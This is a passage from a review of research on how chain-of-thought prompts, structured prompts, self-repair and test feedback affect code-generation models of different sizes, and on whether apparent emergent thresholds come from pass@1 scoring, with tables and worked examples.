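The exact wording also mattered. The researchers tried 11 comments on the small models, using 82 HumanEval problems, half of the full set. The tuned Qwen 1.5B scored 47.6% with a direct prompt and 34.1% with the step-by-step comment, but 48.8% with "# Plan your solution before coding", which is a similar request. Asking a model to think first therefore does not always lower its score.

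Some of the paper's other figures are unreliable. It reports a significant loss for the CodeLlama 7B base model on a stated sample of 50 problems, but the percentages it gives are impossible with 50 problems. The DeepSeek base model scored 29.8% on all 500 MBPP tasks but only 2.0% on the half used to compare comments, while the other three small models scored about the same on both.

### How much of the loss comes from the token limit

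Ghoshal and colleagues' main explanation for the harm is that answers were truncated at the 512-token limit before the code was complete. For the tuned Qwen 1.5B on HumanEval, the comment raised the share of truncated answers from 1.2% (two problems) to 9.1% (15 problems). All of these answers failed. The researchers estimate that truncation caused a drop of about five points, roughly a third of the loss.

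The model also did worse on complete answers. It solved 108 of 162 (66.7%) with the direct prompt and 78 of 149 (52.3%) with the comment, a fall of 14.4 points. (These totals differ by a few problems from those in the main results, so they probably come from a separate run.) Even if the model would otherwise have solved all 15 of the problems with truncated answers, truncation would explain only half of the 30-problem loss.

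Ghoshal and colleagues did not sort the remaining failures by cause, so wrong reasoning is a plausible but untested explanation. Some of these failures may be undetected truncation, because the researchers counted an answer as complete if it contained any finished block of code, and a model that writes out its reasoning may produce a short fragment before the real program. The paper does not include a second run with a much higher length limit, which would show how much of the loss is due to length.

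The researchers also use truncation to explain why the harm disappears in larger models. When the tuned 14B model reached the limit, its answer already contained a complete block of code in 71.7% of cases. They do not report how often the 7B and 14B models reached the limit. Truncation can explain only the part of the loss that it caused at 1.5B. The larger part, which occurred among complete answers, also disappeared by 7B and needs another explanation, such as better reasoning or a different style of answer.

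### Why the base models appeared to gain so much

The base models' direct scores are far below those other evaluators have reported. The table compares them, in percent, with the HumanEval scores in the *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report*.

| Size | Base, direct | Base, step-by-step | Base, developers' score | Tuned, direct | Tuned, developers' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 9.8 | 23.2 | 43.9 | 64.6 | 70.7 |
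| 7B | 17.7 | 34.1 | 61.6 | 84.1 | 88.4 |
| 14B | 15.9 | 44.5 | 64.0 | 84.1 | 89.6 |

The tuned models came within about six points of their developers' scores, but the base models scored 34 to 48 points below theirs. Even with the step-by-step comment, the base models were still about 20 points or more below. *Seed-Coder* (2025), a report on a competing code model, lists even higher scores for the Qwen base models, 72.0% at 7B and 83.5% at 14B. Scores for base models depend on the test set-up, but both reports put the 7B model far above 17.7%.

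A base model only continues text, so it may keep writing after the function is finished or produce something the scorer cannot use. With the direct prompt, 48.2% of the 1.5B base model's answers were truncated, and only 19% of the rest passed. With the comment, truncation fell to 38.4% and the pass rate among the rest rose to 34%. The average answer also fell from 317 to 253 tokens, so the model probably had not started to write out its reasoning. Ghoshal and colleagues suggest that the base model reads the comment as documentation, the kind that often precedes code.

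Their tests of other comments support this reading. On the 82 problems, the 1.5B base model scored 4.9% with the direct prompt and higher with all 11 comments. It scored 15.9% with the step-by-step comment and 22.0% with "# Use type hints throughout". Type hints label the kind of value a function takes or returns, so this comment does not ask for reasoning.

The step-by-step comment therefore mostly corrected a badly posed request. The larger base models had more ability that the direct prompt failed to bring out, so the rise in the base models' gain from 13.4 to 28.7 points is not good evidence that reasoning helps larger models more. The comment closed a little over a third of the gap to the developers' score at 1.5B and 7B, and about three-fifths at 14B. The gain in the base models and the loss in the tuned one probably have different causes, which also weakens the paper's central claim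 that instruction tuning reverses the effect of step-by-step prompts.

### Harm without visible reasoning, and in larger models

A prompt can make a small model perform worse even when it asks the model to output only code. Cheng and Mastropaolo (2026), in *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models*, varied the system prompt, which is the set of instructions a developer places before the user's request. They wrote five versions, each adding one instruction to the version before it. The fourth told the model to think step by step but keep its reasoning private. The table shows pass@1, in percent, for instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder models on 230 Java tasks, with greedy decoding and no examples.

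| Model | Plain request | + follow the signature | + handle errors | + reason privately | + cover edge cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 32.6 | 35.7 | 27.4 | 27.0 | 26.5 |
| 7B | 32.6 | 36.5 | 35.7 | 36.1 | 35.2 |
| 32B | 37.4 | 37.4 | 41.7 | 42.6 | 39.6 |

The 1.5B model scored 5.7 points lower with the private-reasoning prompt than with the plain request, while the 32B model scored 5.2 points higher. Most of both changes had already appeared with the instruction to handle errors, and adding the instruction to reason changed each model's result by only one or two problems. A study that compared only the plain and private-reasoning prompts might have missed this and concluded that step-by-step reasoning needs a large model. The 1.5B model seems to have struggled with an extra requirement on the code. None of the differences was statistically significant on the 230 Python tasks.

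When Cheng and Mastropaolo added three fixed examples to the plain request, scores dropped most for the larger models. On the Java tasks, the 32B model fell from 37.4% to 7.0% and the 7B model from 32.6% to 13.0%, while the 1.5B model lost three points. More detailed system prompts recovered part of the loss in the larger models.

Jin and colleagues also report that "Let's think step by step" often lowers scores. Once the swapped averages in their paper are corrected, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and GPT-3.5, the weakest of their six models, gained about one point each. The other four lost 0.7 to 5.7 points, and Qwen3-Coder 480B lost the most.

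Jin and colleagues attribute the losses to faulty reasoning they saw in the models' answers. Badly formatted answers may also have lowered the scores of the two Qwen3-Coder models. With the step-by-step prompt, the 30B and 480B models both fell from 31.8% to 14.2% on BigCodeBench, a set of tasks that call many software libraries, and both scored 86.0% on HumanEval. Models that differ 16-fold in size would be unlikely to reason equally badly on two benchmarks. The same prompt raised their average scores by 1.4 and 2.2 points on the versions of HumanEval in 12 programming languages.

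### Structured prompts for hardware code

In *VeriInteresting*, Collini, Hennessee and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on Verilog, a language for describing electronic circuits. Structured prompts helped small code-specialised models most, contrary to the usual pattern in which gains require large models. The structured prompt used DSPy to present the task in labelled fields and require the code in a separate field. A second version added a field for step-by-step reasoning before the code.

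The evaluation used two benchmarks. VeriThoughts formally checks that the circuit behaves like a reference circuit for every possible input, while VerilogEval simulates the circuit on a fixed set of inputs. Each model wrote 20 answers per task. The table shows pass@1, in percent, for the plain prompt, the structured prompt and the structured prompt with reasoning, in that order.

| Model | VeriThoughts | VerilogEval |
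|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 42.8 / 66.1 / 43.9 | 18.8 / 18.0 / 16.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 61.5 / 64.9 / 62.5 | 31.4 / 36.4 / 33.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 71.8 / 75.1 / 71.5 | 36.1 / 40.6 / 37.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 67.3 / 24.9 / 73.8 | 42.8 / 13.8 / 42.7 |
| VeriReason 7B | 59.1 / 66.2 / 62.6 | 34.4 / 36.0 / 32.7 |
| VeriThoughts 7B | 76.4 / 43.3 / 23.8 | 42.5 / 21.5 / 15.6 |
| VeriThoughts 14B | 74.9 / 32.3 / 17.9 | 38.1 / 13.0 / 10.1 |

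The evidence that structured prompts help small models comes largely from one result, the 3B Qwen2.5-Coder model's gain of 23.3 points on VeriThoughts. On VerilogEval the same model lost 0.8 points, while the 7B and 14B models gained about five each. Adding a reasoning field to the structured prompt lowered pass@1 for all three models on both benchmarks. The 3B model lost 22.2 points on VeriThoughts, nearly all it had gained from the structured prompt, and the other losses were between 1.5 and 3.6 points.

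The models in the last three rows had extra training on Verilog. VeriReason 7B improved with the structured prompt, but VeriThoughts 7B lost 33 points on the VeriThoughts benchmark, and a further 20 when the prompt also asked for reasoning. VeriThoughts 14B lost even more. Collini and colleagues attribute the losses to training that taught the VeriThoughts models to reply in one fixed format and weakened their ability to follow other instructions. These models' training examples had included written reasoning, so the unfamiliar format is a more likely cause than the request to reason.

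For DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B, adding reasoning to the structured prompt raised the VeriThoughts score by almost 49 points. But the structured prompt alone had scored 42 points below the plain prompt, so most of this gain again only made up for that drop. Compared with the plain prompt, the structured prompt with reasoning gained 6.5 points on VeriThoughts and essentially none on VerilogEval.

Even GPT-5 mini, a strong commercial model, lost points because of the form of its answers. When Collini and colleagues asked it to rewrite each specification before coding, its score on VeriThoughts fell from 92.5% to 51.4%. It had often added a testbench (code for testing the circuit), which made the automatic evaluation fail. Once the researchers removed the testbenches, it scored about as well as with the other prompts.

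### Training, output limits and size as separate causes

The strongest evidence concerns training. VeriReason 7B and VeriThoughts 7B are the same size but respond to the same structured prompt in opposite ways, and the tuned Qwen 1.5B and DeepSeek 1.3B models also differ sharply. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (2026) reports that instruction tuning can have another side effect, making Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder models worse at filling in missing parts of existing code, a task they learned in their original training.

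Output limits cause some harm, but none of these studies varied only the limit. Step-by-step prompts also don't always lead to longer answers. Across the eight models from 7B to 34B that Al Mamun and Uddin kept in their comparison of prompts, the step-by-step prompt raised the average score from 61.8% to 63.9% and reduced the average number of tokens, prompt and reply combined, from 878 to 707. Models trained to reason often did so in the code field when they had no separate reasoning field, and adding one made their answers more concise. The averages exclude the three smallest models, two of which had failed to keep to the required format, so they don't show whether the prompt harms models below 7B.

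The evidence that small size causes the harm from step-by-step prompts comes mainly from the tuned Qwen2.5-Coder models. The harm appeared at 1.5B and was gone by 7B, both in Ghoshal and colleagues' HumanEval test and in Cheng and Mastropaolo's Java test. Other families don't show this pattern. DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B was barely affected, and Qwen3-Coder 480B lost nearly six points on average. To isolate the effect of size, researchers would need to test several model families with a token limit that no model reaches, and check by hand whether each failed answer contains a wrong program or a correct one that the scorer missed.

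## Harder problems, repeated attempts and feedback from running the code

Most tests of step-by-step prompts gave each model one attempt at fairly easy problems. In practice, a developer can let a model try many times, run each program and pass the results back. Agent software now works largely this way. Problem difficulty and the number of attempts both affect how much a technique helps, and even which models appear to benefit.

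### How a repair loop works

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) divides self-repair into four stages. The model writes a program, and a computer runs it on a set of tests. If a test fails, the model uses the program and the error message to write an explanation of what went wrong. It then writes a corrected program based on that explanation, and the loop can start again.

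To benefit from feedback, a model must find the fault, state a repair and carry it out without breaking anything else. A message that a variable is undefined makes the fault easy to find and nearly specifies the repair, while a message that the program returned 3 instead of 5 shows only the symptom. *Feedback Over Form* (McAndrews, 2026) tested models from 1B to 3B on HumanEval. They fixed 50% to 67% of undefined-name errors, depending on the set-up, but only 4% to 24% of wrong outputs. When the repair loop continued after a program had passed, Llama 3.2 3B broke 43% of its correct programs, while Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, a code-specialised model of the same size, broke 14%.

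The loop also gives the model extra attempts, which would raise its score even without feedback. A fairer comparison is resampling, which gives the model the same number of independent attempts. Repair beats resampling only if repairing a failed program is more likely to solve the problem than starting again. Both chances rise with the model's ability and fall with the problem's difficulty, so it is hard to predict which models will benefit from repair.

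### Two early results on weaker models

In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) had a model write its own tests, reflect in words on any failure and try again. GPT-4's pass@1 on HumanEval rose from 80.1% to 91.0%. StarChat-beta, a much weaker open model, scored 26% both with and without the method. The researchers concluded that only larger and more capable models can work out what to correct in their own programs, a skill they called "emergent".

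That conclusion is based on one weak model and one benchmark. The method also requires good tests, so StarChat-beta may have failed at writing tests rather than at repairing code. Even GPT-4's score fell from 80.1% to 77.1% on MBPP's Python problems, where 16.3% of the programs that passed its own tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. The baseline was a single attempt, so the comparison did not separate the benefit of reflection from the benefit of trying again.

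Olausson and colleagues compared self-repair with resampling. On HumanEval, Code Llama 13B scored up to 10% higher with self-repair, in relative terms. On 300 harder problems from the APPS collection, self-repair mostly did no better than resampling for Code Llama and GPT-3.5, and only GPT-4 clearly gained, by up to 8%. The split between first attempts and repairs also mattered. On APPS, GPT-4 did 5% better than resampling with ten first attempts and one repair of each, but 3% worse with two first attempts and ten repairs of each.

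The researchers then replaced the model's explanation of the fault with one from a stronger model. On APPS, Code Llama did better with explanations from GPT-3.5 than it did by resampling or by using its own explanations. It could make repairs that it could not work out itself, just as some coders could follow plans that they could not write.

GPT-4 was also weak at explaining why its programs failed. Human programmers wrote explanations for 40 of its failed programs, and GPT-4's repairs succeeded 52.6% of the time with these, up from 33.3% with its own. The researchers judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations obviously inaccurate, compared with seven of 80 from people. Even with human explanations, most repairs on competition-level problems failed, although the success rate rose from 3.7% to 14.7%.

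### Sixty-three prompts on contest problems

*What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?* (Zheng, Decugis et al., 2024) tested many more prompts, mainly on Meta's Llama 3.0 and 3.1 models at 8B and 70B, with smaller tests on Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o. It used 165 programming contest problems from CodeContests and 1,000 from TACO, which has five levels of difficulty.

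Their first experiment used no feedback. They combined eight reasoning prompts, which ask for some analysis before the program, with six instruction prompts, which shape the program itself. For example, one reasoning prompt asks the model to restate the problem, and one instruction prompt asks for a weak solution followed by a better one. Either kind can be left out, so there are 9 × 7 = 63 combinations, including the direct prompt.

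The table shows pass@1 and pass@100 on CodeContests, in percent. For each model, the best and worst combinations are those with the highest and lowest pass@100.

| Model | Direct | Worst combination | Best combination | Best gain in pass@100 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0 8B | 1.6 / 12.3 | 1.4 / 11.8 | 1.5 / 17.3 | +5.0 |
| Llama 3.0 70B | 3.8 / 23.8 | 5.6 / 21.0 | 5.3 / 33.1 | +9.3 |
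| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.8 / 22.8 | 2.9 / 21.1 | 4.0 / 26.1 | +3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.7 / 48.9 | 13.2 / 43.5 | 16.1 / 54.1 | +5.2 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that these prompts help large models most. Within each generation, the 70B model did gain more percentage points than the 8B model. In relative terms, though, the 8B models gained slightly more, 41% against 39% for Llama 3.0 and 14% against 11% for Llama 3.1. Llama 3.0 8B gained almost as many percentage points as Llama 3.1 70B.

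The gain depends heavily on the number of attempts. For Llama 3.1 70B, the best combination raised pass@100 by 5.2 points but lowered pass@1 by 0.6. This can happen when a prompt makes the attempts more varied. Suppose a model solves one problem in 50% of attempts and another in none. If a new prompt changes these rates to 40% and 5%, average pass@1 falls from 25% to 22.5%, but pass@100 rises from 50% to nearly 100%, because the model will almost certainly solve the second problem at least once in 100 attempts.

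Some prompt combinations lowered scores at any number of attempts. The worst one reduced Llama 3.1 70B's pass@1 by 3.5 points and its pass@100 by 5.4. Some prompts led models to plan a brute-force search that was too slow for the time limit. In other cases, the model did not follow the instruction. When asked for a weak solution and then a better one, Llama 3.1 8B once wrote the same algorithm twice and described the second version as an improvement.

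With one attempt, the 8B models did best with reasoning prompts that simplify the problem, such as a request to explain how each example input leads to its output. The larger models gained most from prompts to write part of the solution first, such as descriptions of the helper functions they would need. A researcher who tested only the second kind of prompt could conclude that reasoning prompts need a large model. With 100 attempts, however, the prompts ranked similarly for small and large models.

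### Adding feedback from tests

In a second experiment, the models could revise a failed program up to twice after seeing which public tests it had failed. The final score also depended on private tests that the models never saw. Zheng and colleagues measured pass n@k, the chance that at least one submitted program is correct when a model writes k programs and the evaluator submits n of them, chosen by their results on the public tests. They could therefore use pass 1@3 to compare a program and its revisions with three independent programs.

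The table shows pass 1@3 on CodeContests, in percent. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, and a higher temperature gives more varied programs.

| Model | Temperature | Independent attempts | With reasoning prompts | With feedback | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0 8B | 1.0 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Llama 3.0 70B | 1.0 | 9.6 | 10.4 | 10.1 | 11.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0 | 7.7 | 8.0 | 7.0 | 6.9 |
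| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 | 24.1 | 26.4 | 24.1 | 27.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.2 | 27.3 | 28.9 | 29.5 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.2 | 32.9 | 31.8 | 35.4 | 40.1 |
| GPT-4o | 0.2 | 27.6 | 29.0 | 23.1 | 31.5 |

Combining feedback with reasoning prompts seems to help only models above a certain size. Both 8B models scored slightly lower, the 70B models improved, and the 405B model improved most, by 7.2 points. Feedback alone fits this pattern less well, because GPT-4o lost 4.5 points with it.

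Whether the 8B model did worse also depended on the number of attempts. In a separate test, each of four kinds of feedback lowered Llama 3.1 8B's pass 1@3 from 11.9% to between 9.9% and 10.9%, but raised its pass 100@300 from 28.0% to between 29.1% and 30.9%.

Further training increased the gain from feedback without making the model larger. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B on its own successful solutions from the feedback loop, with the reasoning prompts removed. Before this training, feedback alone added nothing to the model's pass 1@3 at temperature 1.0. Afterwards it added 3.5 points, raising the score from 26.2% to 29.7%, which was higher than the original model's score with both feedback and reasoning prompts.

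### Why the best of many prompts looks too good

A score partly reflects luck, so the highest of many scores is likely to be a lucky one. Suppose none of the 62 alternatives to the direct prompt has any real effect, and each score varies by chance with a standard deviation of one point. The best alternative will still appear to gain about 2.3 points on average, and the worst will appear to lose as much. To avoid this, researchers can choose the prompt on one set of tasks and measure its gain on another.

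Zheng and colleagues only partly separated the problems they used to choose prompts from those they used to measure gains. They drew up their list of prompts using 500 separate training problems, but they picked each model's best combination on the same CodeContests problems that they used to report its gain. In one check, they found that the combination that worked best for Llama 3.0 8B on TACO also helped two Llama 3.1 models, but they did not test it on new problems.

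The researchers also tested the feedback-loop prompts from CodeContests on TACO. With Llama 3.1 70B, adding these prompts to feedback raised pass 1@3 by 3.6 points on CodeContests, but by an average of only 1.0 point across TACO's five difficulty levels. Luck in selecting the prompts on CodeContests may explain part of the difference, though the problems also differ. TACO was also not an entirely independent test, because it includes problems from CodeContests and the researchers' appendix describes one of the prompts as having worked best on both benchmarks.

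In another calculation, they picked the best of the 63 combinations separately for each problem after seeing the results. This selection raised Llama 3.1 8B's pass@100 from 26.1% to 41.5%, which they present as an upper bound, not an achievable score. McAndrews encountered the same problem with selection in an automatic search over repair set-ups. One set-up solved 22 of 25 problems during its search and another solved 21 in a different search, but the second did better on the full benchmark.

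### Self-repair in more recent models

*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) tested seven models from 2024 and 2025, the smallest being Llama 3.1 8B. With up to four repairs, all seven scored higher on HumanEval than they had on their first attempt, by 4.9 to 17.1 points. The 8B model rose from 67.1% to 76.8%, so a small open model can now gain from self-repair in a way that StarChat-beta did not.

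Repair had mixed results compared with resampling. Five fresh attempts took the 8B model to 79.9%, about five problems more than repair. Llama 3.3 70B did better with repair, solving 93.3% against 90.9% with resampling, a difference of four problems. Arimbur used greedy decoding for repair and a temperature of 0.8 for resampling, so feedback was not the only difference between the two methods. The error messages also came from the same tests used for scoring.

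*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) used the same temperature for both. The table shows the percentage of 378 Python problems that Qwen2.5-Coder models solved within eight retries, with gains in percentage points.

| Model | First attempt | Resampling | Repair with test results | Gain over first attempt | Gain over resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 56.6 | 74.9 | 68.8 | +12.2 | −6.1 |
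| 3B | 59.8 | 77.8 | 73.5 | +13.7 | −4.3 |
| 7B | 70.9 | 82.0 | 81.0 | +10.1 | −1.0 |

Repair seems to do better than a single attempt for all three models, but no better than resampling for any of them. Verma attributes repair's weaker results to anchoring, meaning that a model that sees its failed program tends to write nearly the same one again. This happened in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% under resampling. Telling the model only that its program was wrong worked about as well as showing it the actual test results.

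How much anchoring lowered scores depended on more than model size. When shown its own failed program without test results, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B scored 13.8 points lower than with resampling, while Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B scored only 6.1 points lower. The DeepSeek model had solved just 20.1% of the problems on its first attempt, and a weaker model's failed program is usually a worse starting point for a repair.

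İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, tested models from 0.5B to 1.5B parameters on 290 cases in which eight earlier attempts had all failed. The models solved 26 with fresh attempts, but only eight when shown just the failed program. Adding facts from the test run brought the number back to 26. The test results therefore helped, but only enough to offset the harm from showing the failed program.

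Stronger models have trouble with repair too. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* found that most models did not make more precise edits when given tests and error messages, and tended to rewrite the code instead. Training models to reason may help. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026), the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini gained more from feedback on 32 difficult problems than DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-mini did. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 are the same size, so size does not explain the difference between those two.

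The choice between points and relative gains matters here too. *A-ProS* (2026) reports that feedback more than doubled the number of contest-final problems GPT-5 solved, adding between 46 and 51 problems. GPT-4 had a larger relative gain, up to 153%, but still solved fewer problems, so the larger percentage does not show that it used feedback better.

### How a threshold can depend on the problem

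A technique can have the same underlying effect on two models and still appear to need the larger one. Suppose it triples the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). The table shows the results for two hypothetical models, with one attempt per problem.

| Model | Easy problem | Gain (points) | Hard problem | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50% → 75% | +25 | 2% → 5.8% | +3.8 |
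| Large | 98% → 99.3% | +1.3 | 50% → 75% | +25 |

On hard problems, the technique seems to need a large model, because the small model gains only 3.8 points on a single attempt, which a small benchmark could easily miss. On easy problems, it seems to help only the small model. But with ten attempts at the hard problem, the technique raises the small model's chance of solving it from 18% to 45%, while the large model almost always succeeds with or without the technique.

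The TACO results show a similar interaction in a real model. The table gives Llama 3.1 70B's scores with feedback, in percent, and the gain from adding reasoning prompts, in percentage points.

| Difficulty | Pass 1@3 | Gain | Pass 100@300 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 31.6 | +0.7 | 60.2 | −0.4 |
| Medium | 14.2 | +0.8 | 44.6 | +1.6 |
| Medium-hard | 9.5 | +1.3 | 36.2 | +2.3 |
| Hard | 4.4 | +1.4 | 20.6 | +2.2 |
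| Very hard | 1.8 | +0.8 | 9.0 | +2.8 |

The gain was largest on hard problems with one submission and on very hard problems with 100. These differences between levels are small given that each level had 200 problems. The design also contributed to them, because the model received reasoning prompts only after its first program had failed, which happened less often on easy problems.

The same can happen with small models. With the best prompts, Llama 3.0 8B's pass@100 on the very hard problems rose from 2.1% to 3.9%, a gain of only about four problems out of 200. In tests by Olausson and colleagues, Code Llama 13B gained from self-repair on HumanEval but not on APPS.

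## How scoring rules and few model sizes can produce an apparent threshold

Pass@1 counts a program as correct only if it passes every test, so a single mistake can make a mostly correct program fail. Suppose a program needs ten correct steps, and a model gets each step right with the same probability, independently of the others. The model's chance of writing a working program is that probability raised to the tenth power.

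| Accuracy per step | Chance that all ten steps are correct |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |

Each model in the table is only somewhat better at the individual steps than the one above it, but the first model solves very few problems as measured by pass@1, while the last solves most of them. On a chart of pass@1 against model size, this steady improvement could easily look like a threshold.

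### The argument that emergent abilities come from the scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, used this kind of arithmetic to challenge the June 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues. They started from the observation that a model's loss falls smoothly as the model grows. Loss measures how little probability a model gives to the correct next token, so lower is better. With a loss of ℓ per token, the model picks the right token with probability e^(−ℓ). If errors are independent, it gets an answer of L tokens entirely right with probability

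e^(−ℓL).

For longer answers, this probability starts to rise at larger model sizes and rises more steeply. The expected number of wrong tokens, L × (1 − e^(−ℓ)), changes much more gradually. The researchers acknowledge that the independence assumption is false, but the resulting curves resemble the published ones.

They tested the idea on four GPT-3 models, from 350M to 175B parameters, which had to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When answers had four or five digits and were scored by exact match, the ability seemed to appear suddenly as the models got larger. The jump disappeared when the researchers scored the same outputs by the number of tokens that had to be added, deleted or replaced to correct them. It also disappeared under exact match when they generated many more test problems, which showed that even the smallest model was right more often than chance.

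Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under exact-match scoring or a multiple-choice rule that gives credit only if the correct option has the highest probability. This is weaker evidence that the rules create the jumps if most BIG-Bench tasks use them anyway. In a more direct test, jumps that Google's LaMDA models had shown under the multiple-choice rule vanished under the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the correct answer. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that some claimed emergent abilities are products of the analysis, but said that others might be real.

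*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (Son, Ko and Choi, 2025) found a similar pattern in questions about Korean dates and zodiac signs that take five to seven steps to solve. Weaker models solved almost none of them, and scores rose sharply among stronger ones. A second model compared each answer with a worked solution and marked the step where it went wrong. Straight lines fitted to the weaker models predicted the stronger models' accuracy at every intermediate step, but not at the last one. The last step in the zodiac questions is a simple division, which is unlikely to be a newly acquired ability. The researchers suspect that errors accumulated from earlier steps, but did not test this by breaking the questions into smaller parts.

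Evaluators of code can also give partial credit. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026), a study of rarely used programming languages, reports the share of tests a program passes alongside pass@1. A program that passes three of four tests scores 0.75 on the share of tests passed and zero on pass@1. Partial credit can reveal improvement that pass@1 misses, but a program that fails one test may be useless, and a trivial program may pass some tests by luck. So even if partial credit rises smoothly, a jump in working programs still matters just as much to the people who need them.

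### Measuring very low pass rates in code

In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) kept pass-or-fail scoring but measured pass rates more finely. Their method, PassUntil, has a model generate answers to a task until one or two have passed, then divides the number of passes by the number of attempts. With up to 100,000 attempts per task, it can detect pass rates that an ordinary test would record as zero.

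The researchers trained models from 0.03B to 2.4B parameters, mainly on code. On HumanEval, the pass rate rose smoothly with size. A curve fitted to the models up to 1.5B predicted a pass rate of 5.987% for the 2.4B model, and the actual rate was 5.990%. The match was partly luck, since the same method had a relative error of about 3% for a second series of models trained on a mixture of code and general text. But in neither series did programming ability suddenly begin at a particular size. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites related evidence from DataDecide, a set of models trained on 25 different collections of text. When researchers used measures based on the probability of correct answers, results on HumanEval and MBPP were more than 80% predictable from tiny training runs.

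A score of zero both with and without a prompting technique therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the technique helps. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of solving each task and a planning prompt triples it. With one attempt at each of 156 tasks, the number in Jiang and colleagues' test of self-planning, the model would score zero 86% of the time without the prompt and 63% of the time with it. The three smallest models in that test scored zero or close to it under every condition. Planning may have multiplied their chances or done nothing, and 156 tasks are too few to tell which. The difference might matter to a developer who can generate and test thousands of programs, though not to one who runs a single attempt.

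### Jumps that remain under smoother measures

Some jumps remain even when the measure changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, from 300M to 32B parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 sets of questions, none about programming. On eight sets, scores improved steadily as the training loss fell. The other four were MMLU and C-Eval (multiple-choice exams in English and Chinese), the GSM8K maths problems, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2.

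The researchers rescored the two exams by the probability each model gave to the correct option, and the turning point remained. The Brier score improved earlier, but only towards the value a model gets by giving all four options equal probability. They did not repeat this check on the maths problems, which they had tested with chain-of-thought prompts, so compounding errors may still explain the turning point there.

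Hu and colleagues also found jumps they could not explain by scoring. On five of eight tasks that required models to pick up unusual patterns from examples, success grew faster with size than their smooth curve predicted. They proved that chaining several steps would instead make success grow more slowly than the curve, because the hardest step increasingly limits overall success. However, each task had only 20 questions, and the proof assumes that success at each step follows the curve.

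A third possibility is that the jumps are real but depend partly on chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained 200 copies of a small model at each of several sizes. The copies differed only in their random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training data. They learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the copies split into two groups, one that mostly failed and one that mostly succeeded. The split remained when the researchers replaced exact match with the loss on the worst-predicted token.

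As the models grew, the share of copies that succeeded rose gradually, while the result of a typical copy switched abruptly from failure to success. No copy succeeded until the models had three layers or, in a separate series, two attention heads per layer (components that let the model relate tokens to one another). There was also, then, a real minimum size, but it was well below the size at which most copies succeeded.

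The researchers found similar groups in a real language model. They reset the last layers of Qwen2.5 0.5B in 80 different ways and retrained each copy on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, one group of copies scored near zero, mostly because they never learned to give a valid multiple-choice answer. The other group scored about 25%, the level of guessing, or higher. The 1.5B model always learned the format from the same mixture, and the 0.5B model always learned it when the share of questions rose above 20%, so a larger share of relevant training data had much the same effect as more parameters.

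The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not others, because researchers have also observed sharp transitions in continuous measures and inside models during training. There is less evidence for code generation, but the smooth HumanEval curves make it unlikely that basic programming ability starts suddenly. These curves do not show whether the gain from a prompt starts suddenly, because a gain is the difference between two scores and can change with model size differently from either score.

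### One constant benefit seen at different strengths

Let x stand for a model's capability on some scale, and let σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from zero to one. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability σ(2(x − 3)) when asked directly, and with probability σ(2(x − 2)) when the prompt includes some technique. The second curve is the first moved one unit to the left, so the technique is always worth exactly one unit of capability. The gain is

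σ(2(x − 2)) − σ(2(x − 3)).

| Capability x | Direct | With the technique | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 2 |
| 1 | 1.8% | 11.9% | 10 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 50.0% | 38 |
| 2.5 | 26.9% | 73.1% | 46 |
| 3 | 50.0% | 88.1% | 38 |
| 4 | 88.1% | 98.2% | 10 |
| 5 | 98.2% | 99.8% | 2 |

The same constant benefit could lead two researchers to different conclusions. One who tested models at 0, 1 and 2 would see gains of 2, 10 and 38 points and might report that the technique needs a capable model. Another who tested models at 3, 4 and 5 would see gains of 38, 10 and 2 points and might report that strong models no longer need it.

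The benefit is constant in terms of the odds of success. Moving the curve by one unit multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4, at every level of capability. For a direct success rate p and an odds multiplier k, the rate with the technique is

kp / (1 − p + kp).

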